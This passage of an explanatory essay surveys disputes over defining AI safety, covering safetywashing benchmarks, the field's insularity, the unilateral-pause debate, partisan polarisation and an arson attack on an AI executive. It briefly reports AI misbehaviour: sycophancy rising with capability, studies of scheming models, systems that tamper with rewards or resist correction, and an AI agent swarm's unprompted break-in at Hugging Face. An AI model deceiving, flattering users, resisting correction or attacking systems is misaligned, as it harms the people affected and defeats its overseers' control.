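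The broader term, "AI safety", did attract people, but some of them weren't interested in extinction. Krueger was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, and his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called his own research "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". People worried about extinction had popularised the longer term to distinguish their work from everything else "AI safety" had come to cover. The Future of Life Institute uses the longer term for its research community.

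Others switched to "alignment", but the meaning of that term has changed too. A researcher recently told Krueger that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes this history. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, she says that AI safety always covered a wide range of harms and that others were trying to narrow it. She and Krueger may be describing different things. Academics and company staff were already working on harmful algorithms, but until recently those who studied bias and surveillance saw their field as separate, according to Albergotti.

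### From "safety" to "security"

By early 2024, the American AI Safety Institute was responsible for issues ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Some people in the industry feared that conservatives would see safety as "woke AI", especially after Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as Black. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought people should name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes.

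Krueger thinks the fear was justified. He writes that the Trump administration and technology companies conflated AI safety with "wokeness", then used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction as well. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. According to Making Science Public's *AI safety* (2024), some observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

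A broad definition probably wasn't the only reason for the new names. The British institute's name also lost the word "safety", even though Nelson had criticised the institute for focusing too narrowly on technical problems in future advanced AI.

"Security" is also an awkward name for work on loss of control, because it usually means protection against an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, including when nobody is attacking it. A system that pursues the wrong goal without outside interference is therefore a safety problem, and the one that early safety researchers feared most. But the new name does not seem to have ended safety work at the British institute, which had dozens of safety staff in 2025.

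### The case for a broad definition

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), argues that AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, rather than cover only catastrophes caused by future systems. This broader definition still leaves out some work, such as research on whether a government may legitimately let AI make a decision, because that research is mostly not about preventing harm.

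They argue that the narrow definition doesn't fit what safety researchers do. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as looking inside a model to see how it reaches an answer are useful against many kinds of harm. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the narrow definition keeps useful people out. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the team that linked its results to future superintelligence would count as doing safety research. Governments that consulted "AI safety experts" would then hear from only one group. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams, and both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences.

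One worry is that work on catastrophes would lose out in a broader field. Advocates of a broader field reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still win funding if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not prevent more harm.

A 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than AI has caused so far. Preventing catastrophe would easily come first by this measure, unless the true chance is much smaller or research can do little to reduce it. Two people could accept the same broad definition of AI safety and still fund completely different work because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how much research can reduce that risk.

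Their argument also assumes that a broad field would choose projects on merit, but donors and politicians often prefer problems with visible victims and quick results. A separate name can protect work on a danger that has not yet happened. That is a good reason to keep a term like "existential safety" for part of the field, while still accepting that people working on biased software are making AI safer.

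### What peer-reviewed safety research covers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a review of published research to argue for a broad view of AI safety. It says that equating safety with existential risk can exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general.

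They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as programs that misclassify an image because it is slightly corrupted. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and it included the few papers directly about existential risk.

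The search terms made a result like this more likely, because "robust" is a common word in ordinary machine-learning research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reduced the problem by removing papers that did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive. But they also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, where people worried about extinction published much of their work. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth in safety papers. The review is good evidence that a lot of research fits the broad definition, but not that existential risk was marginal among people who called themselves AI safety researchers.

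The definition of AI safety can also affect survey results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted their field to prioritize AI safety more, compared with just under half in 2016. The later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. The paper warns that the difference in definitions may explain some of the apparent growth in support.

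### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work or a company as making AI safer when it does little or nothing for safety. The word comes from "greenwashing", as when a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment but mainly wants to save on laundry.

A company can use either a broad or a narrow definition of safety to its advantage. Under a broad definition, it can make its chatbot more polite and say it is investing in safety. Under a narrow one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, it can talk about future catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products.

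*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines a measurable version of the problem. Developers often test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a "safety" score goes up whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and converted them to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's converted scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then:

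capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. For *m* models with no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *dₘ*²) / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

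The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if the five most capable models, in order, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety, the correlation is 0.8. These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
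| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

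About half of the safety benchmarks studied were closely tied to capability. Two of the safety benchmarks, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, tracked general ability at least as well as a typical capability benchmark, since the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with each other. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

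Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can differ in how closely they track accuracy, depending on the formula they use. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If model A always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and model B always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But a common measure called the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives A 0.09 and B 0.24, where lower is better. B scores worse only because it is right less often. In language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

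Ren and colleagues give an example of Google DeepMind misusing a benchmark. The company reported a result from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and their study doesn't show how often companies mislead people on purpose.

The correlations also can't show whether a particular safety technique worked on a given model, because they compare different models. And truthful answers are valuable even if they come from greater capability. Ren and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide to research. The alignment benchmarks they used measured whether people liked a model's answers, not whether a very capable system would accept correction.

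Growth could make safetywashing more common, because more grants for safety research give researchers more reason to describe ordinary work as safety research. Ren and colleagues also think people tend to accept work as safety research just because a well-known safety team produced it. Some of the rise in safety papers could therefore be relabelling, which would be hard to detect in a count based on titles and abstracts.

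### Are newer safety tests better?

Later studies suggest that safety is distinct from general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents and found that models with similar general ability could have different safety scores. Among models from the same organisation, the average correlation with capability was −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Both are close to zero, although some of the study's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

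The newer problem is that safety tests of the same trait often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order. Tests of refusal or bias often did not, and many of the correlations between them were near or below zero. A company could therefore choose the test on which its model looks best. This doesn't prove that the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

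Poor statistics are common throughout AI testing, so newcomers to safety aren't solely to blame. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends adopting methods from engineering and risk management, where people have long had to estimate how likely a system is to fail.

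### A closed community

The opposite criticism is that AI safety has been too hard for outsiders to enter. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. These groups drew on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a moral priority.

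Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read about superintelligence in a university club, find a career through the same network and then publish on its forums. Money helped the community grow, particularly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing.

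In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Shazeda Ahmed said that some computer science professors accepted this money as an ordinary grant without asking what its donors wanted to achieve. Her warning about influence is fair, but a professor can accept a grant from people with strong beliefs and still do good research.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes similar problems. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and socialise with each other. Some publish first on LessWrong, an online forum with a more selective sister site that people can join only if existing members trust them. Krueger once asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual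 machine-learning conferences and journals. They typically answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

This has probably wasted some effort. Language processing researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers, kept reinventing existing methods. In this case, the lack of outside contact and the newcomers' inexperience made each other worse.

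A more serious danger is that researchers see what they expect to see. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" AI with ape-language research from about 50 years ago. Some scientists believed they had taught apes sign language, but critics later argued that they had read too much into the animals' gestures. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk but notes that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the studies claiming to have found it. The break-in at Hugging Face was real and unprompted, which is some evidence that the group had not imagined the problem.

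### How the field answers

Safety researchers defend publishing without peer review mainly on the grounds that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Overworked peer reviewers in computer science also increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT. Forums can provide detailed criticism within days, though mostly from people who share the author's assumptions.

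The field is also less uniform than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they show that people in the field disagree about basic questions.

The critics also work largely among themselves. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue and places herself in the AI ethics community, told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics researchers'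 were with other ethics specialists.

Growth has already opened up the field somewhat. Most safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences now come from people with no link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, and all the papers have been peer reviewed.

### Newcomers or insiders?

A growing field can produce more good research while its average quality falls. Suppose a foundation receives 80 genuine safety proposals and 20 that are presented as safety work but are really about making AI more capable. It funds 90% of the genuine proposals and mistakenly funds 20% of the others, so it makes 76 grants, of which 4, or about 5%, are wasted. Later, the subject becomes fashionable, and the foundation receives 160 genuine proposals and 240 of the other kind. If its error rates stay the same, it now makes 192 grants, of which 48, or 25%, are wasted, but it also funds twice as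 many genuine safety projects as before.

The foundation could reduce the waste by turning newcomers away, but it would lose less good research by improving its checks. If only 5% of the relabelled proposals got past its checks, the wasted share would fall to about 8%, and no genuine projects would be lost. Ren and colleagues' main recommendation is one such check. They propose that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report how closely its scores track capability.

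Adding people who think alike to a closed group does little to catch the mistakes they share. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of missing an error, all three will miss it only about 3% of the time. If the same mistaken assumption would make them all miss it, the chance that all three miss it is still 30%. Outsiders help only if they know enough to judge the work and don't share the assumption.

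There is stronger evidence that both dangers exist than that either has done much damage. Ren and colleagues showed that safetywashing would be easy, and Ahmed and colleagues showed how closely connected the community was, but neither study measured how much bad research resulted. Letting more people in and checking their work more strictly would reduce both dangers, so the field doesn't have to choose which one to address.

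### The example of Fair Trade

Other movements have had to decide how much to involve large companies. Fair Trade began as a way for shoppers to buy from poor producers on fairer terms. Working with major companies and supermarkets helped it reach far more shoppers than its own shops could, but it also seems to have weakened existing standards and encouraged less demanding labels to spread. In 2011, the main American certifier announced it would leave the international Fairtrade system, and it later certified coffee from large plantations, which the international rules did not allow.

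AI companies could put similar pressure on safety standards. They write many of their own safety policies and often choose which outside evaluators get access, so they may replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. Several competing standards would make this worse, because each company could pick the easiest.

The comparison with Fair Trade is weaker in two ways. First, an inspector can check whether a farmer received the promised price, but nobody yet knows how to check that a superintelligence would be safe. This makes empty promises about AI harder to expose, and makes it easier to accuse people of safetywashing when they only disagree about which risks matter. Second, Fair Trade could have helped some farmers without the largest food companies, whereas AI safety can't achieve much without the few companies that train the most capable models.

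The example of Fair Trade therefore supports limiting companies' control over safety standards more than it supports keeping companies out. Illinois's law requiring yearly independent audits partly does this, because a company can't avoid an audit by choosing an easier scheme, though it might still look for a more lenient auditor.

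## What divides the larger safety movement?

Most groups that want to restrain AI companies agree that the companies should not police themselves. They disagree about much else, including whether a careful company should build advanced AI at all. Old allies opposed each other over that question in autumn 2026. American liberals have also become much more worried about AI than conservatives, which could make strong laws harder to pass and easier to repeal.

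### The groups

Early arguments about AI took place mostly among specialists. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, described deep divisions between people who feared far-future risks and people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day. Populists on the left and right have since joined in. Gage lists six factions in American AI politics, and these four want to restrain the industry in some way:

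| Group | Main worry | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | AI could cause a catastrophe | Binding rules for frontier AI companies, or a halt |
| AI ethics researchers | Discrimination, surveillance and exploitation | Companies that disclose how they build AI and answer for the harm it does |
| Left populists | A few rich people control AI | Politicians who refuse the industry's money and stand up to it |
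| Right populists | Big technology companies have too much power | Limits on those companies and their data centres |

The other two factions are the investors and executives who favour light regulation, and the pragmatists who help to write bills.

The populists care more about who owns AI than about how the models behave. In Gage's summary, left populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. A safety advocate would fear a publicly owned superintelligence as much as a privately owned one if nobody knew how to control it.

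Populists on the left and right both opposed data centres in the November ballots, and fear of superintelligence also crosses party lines. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew praise from Steve Bannon, Whoopi Goldberg and Yoshua Bengio, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said they supported independent safety standards, and such standards would give all four groups some of what they want.

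People can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not appear to expect extinction, but he agrees with Dario Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. However, he does not think Amodei should set the pace, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

The groups find it harder to agree on money. Anthropic helps to fund the main safety network, while the left-populist Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which would hurt that network too. On party politics, safety advocates want both parties to take up the issue, while left populists want Democrats to be the party that takes on the industry.

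The dispute between safety advocates and ethics researchers is older, and rests partly on caricature. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) separates the stereotype of each camp from its actual views, and finds real similarities and differences between them.

### The case for staying ahead

Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides safety advocates into one camp that wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first, because it believes someone will build it anyway, and another that thinks nobody should race. Many people fit neither description, such as those who want a global agreement but don't think a fairly responsible company should stop on its own.

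The dispute intensified around the start of November 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Supporters of SURA think a company that takes the danger seriously should stop even if its competitors carry on, and its employees should quit even if they work on safety. They also think a worried country should restrict AI even if China doesn't.

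In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he would most like every government and company to pause together. If they won't, he wants the most careful companies to agree to pause. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for a race. In a race, he would want a careful company to get as far ahead as possible, use the lead to make its most powerful system safer, and release it only when less careful competitors were about to overtake. Nobody will be left to do this if everyone who fears extinction has already quit.

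Decker (2026) adds an economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Extra monitoring costs money, and a company loses time when it delays a risky model. It can do both only if it has a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

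Amodei also wants to stay at the frontier because he thinks a leading company can improve the others. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

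Amodei disagrees more than Alexander does with the people who want to stop. He calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The American government has taken a similar position. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

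### The case for stopping

Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He accepts that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that, but he disputes Alexander's account of the downsides. He argues that resignations can raise the alarm, and that much of the work that makes a pause more likely, such as educating politicians, would also make a race somewhat safer.

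Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compares Alexander's plan with an openly nationalistic one from an American technology entrepreneur. He finds Alexander's plan thoughtful and the other domineering, but argues that both rest on the same reasoning, that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it before the bad people do. A competitor who sees only that AI is being built has the same reason to speed up under either plan.

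Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company publicly stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and see whether others follow. If they don't, the company would resume training.

Irving thinks promising to pause once competitors do is no easier for a company than stopping first, because each company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others were serious, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that stops first can use its own definition of stopping.

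Lifland recommends something similar for countries. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, American development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Others think that people who propose only slowing down misunderstand the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), after reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell where the edge is, but Amodei is more hopeful that developers can look inside their models and notice danger in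 time.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "pacing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. An employee could therefore sign the July letter on pacing and still oppose a pause.

### What the choice depends on

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people disagree. Suppose a careful company is in the lead. Let *L* be the risk of catastrophe if it stays there, *F* the risk if it stops and nobody follows, and *P* the risk if everyone pauses. If *q* is the chance that the others follow, the risk from stopping is *qP* + (1 − *q*)*F*. This is lower than *L* when:

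*q* > (*F* − *L*) / (*F* − *P*)

The figures below are invented, and all assume that a global pause would leave a 5% risk:

| Assumption | Risk if it keeps its lead | Risk if it stops and nobody follows | Chance of others following that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful leader makes AI much safer | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| A careful leader makes little difference | 28% | 30% | 8% |
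| The company resumes after a failed pause | 20% | 22% | 12% |

Alexander and Decker think having a careful company in the lead helps a lot, so they would need good odds of a global pause before giving up that lead. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence would expect the leader's care to matter much less, and would stop even if a global pause were much less likely. Irving's version needs only modest odds even if a careful leader helps a lot, because the company would lose only part of its lead.

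Irving's proposal therefore answers most of Alexander's objection, provided that a company can restart without falling far behind. There is little evidence about whether it can. Anthropic's delay until January is a poor test because its length depends on Anthropic's own progress, not on what its competitors do.

A pause also has to produce something useful. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time, which were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

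### Experts or the public?

For years the safety movement mostly avoided fighting AI companies. Alexander once noted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that readers of his AI safety posts asked about this more than anything else, since regulation had effectively stopped some other industries. Advocates preferred to work in AI companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a report by the research group Social Change Lab, which found most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

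Some groups have since tried protests and hunger strikes. PauseAI wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. It argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement has to be ready before a crisis creates an opportunity. In the same appeal, PauseAI warned that it would run out of money in October 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the subject enormous attention the month before.

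Campaigns about extinction have not drawn large crowds. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Online audiences are far bigger if campaigners pay for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. But views don't show that anyone changed their mind, and a creator's style can change the message, as in a sponsored video titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

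Transformer argues that safety advocates must give up some control of their message to win. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the safety field. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the constituencies that organise will decide what is in it. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants advocates to seek out people who are worried about their children or a local data centre.

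The commentator Anton Leicht thinks this could waste the movement's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A campaign that tries to address everyone's worries could drop the one that safety advocates care about most. Suppose a coalition of parents, unions and safety groups supports a bill that protects children, limits layoffs and requires audits of frontier models. If the industry offers to accept everything except the audits, most of the coalition has good reason to agree.

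The 2026 election suggests that Leicht's fear is realistic, since voters acted on data centres and almost nobody voted on superintelligence. But policies won through expert persuasion have a poor record of lasting. Such persuasion helped to produce the Bletchley declaration and Joe Biden's order on safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked the order without visibly losing votes. Experts can get a policy adopted but probably need voters to protect it. The safest compromise is to work with other groups on measures that benefit them all, while keeping some organisations that work only on preventing catastrophe.

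### Are the parties dividing?

In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) described a dispute mostly within Silicon Valley, where everyone claimed to support AI safety and meant different things by it. The public has since started to divide along political lines. YouGov found a clear change in fear that AI will end humanity, and the Pew Research Center found a similar shift on its question about AI in daily life:

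| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 2021: Democrats 31%, Republicans 45% | 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% |

In YouGov's surveys, the left went from 3 points less worried than the right to 17 points more worried. In Pew's, the left started 14 points less worried and the gap disappeared. The left became about 20 points more worried in both series, while the right changed much less, but the left started so far behind in Pew's surveys that this only brought it level. Pew's 2025 survey also took place before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether a gap has opened since.

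Conservatives still worry about AI. In September 2026, more than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly, though the share of Democrats who said so was 22 points higher. YouGov found a similar gap that month in the share who called AI's risks "very serious".

The change of president may explain some of this. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and in 2026 the White House was promoting AI and working closely with technology executives. But according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump had accepted some regulation by March 2026, with gestures towards child safety and electricity prices, although his goal was still American dominance in AI.

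### What polarisation would cost

Bristow and colleagues treat climate change and Covid-19 as warnings of what happens when a scientific question becomes a political one. Climate change is the better studied of the two. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright documented this split, which at first came mostly from Democrats becoming more convinced. Steady concern about AI among conservatives therefore doesn't rule out a similar split.

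In a 2012 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans who knew the most science were the most divided about climate risk, not the most worried. People who reason well can also use that skill to defend their side's position. If opinion on AI divides in the same way, better explanations of alignment could persuade liberals and have little effect on conservatives.

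Who argues for AI safety may affect public opinion as much as the arguments themselves. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found evidence that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, who often appeared in news coverage of the subject. This is a problem for safety advocates because Democrats are the politicians most likely to pass a strong AI law in 2027, but the more prominently they lead on it, the more Republicans may come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

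Polarisation would damage long-term plans most. The years of slower progress that Lifland wants would probably require an agreement with China. If only one party supported the agreement, and each party had an even chance of winning each presidential election, it would have a one-in-four chance of surviving the next two. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined and left again, so China would have good reason to doubt an American promise to slow down for a decade. A treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate also could not pass without Republican votes.

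### Violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house and released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

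PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many social media users with no link to the safety movement celebrated the attack. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

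One attack can't show that talk of extinction causes violence, but someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may think that hurting them is justified. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence people might have expected, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The second point is persuasive, but the first is weaker because no small group of people could stop climate change by resigning, whereas many safety advocates say that a handful of companies could stop the AI race.

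Critics also still bring up Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, in which he said that governments should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban, not calling for private attacks, but the phrase is easy to repeat without that context.

### Backlash and failed predictions

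In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that they sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. This criticism serves the interests of his company, which was selling AI at the time. But the loss of official interest in safety before the 2025 Paris summit fits his account, even if competition with China probably mattered more.

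Eight months later, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could, within six to twelve months, be capable of taking over the entire internet. People will be able to judge by September 2027 whether he was roughly right. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Both forecasts could be correct, since a swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without threatening human survival.

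Other critics object to the movement's reliance on fear. Semafor compared one detailed plan for a pause of a couple of years to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. One complaint, made in Fortune, is that warnings like Coxon's leave people unsure what to do. This is often fair, but less so of PauseAI or Irving, who make specific demands.

A year without a disaster would probably damage the movement's credibility more than it should. Paul Christiano put the risk of catastrophe over the following year at 4%. On that estimate, the year had a 96% chance of passing safely, compared with 99.9% for a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1%, so a safe year would be very weak evidence against Christiano. Few people will do that arithmetic, and campaigners who warn of extinction by 2030 without giving a probability make it easy for the public to conclude in 2030 that the campaigners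 were wrong.
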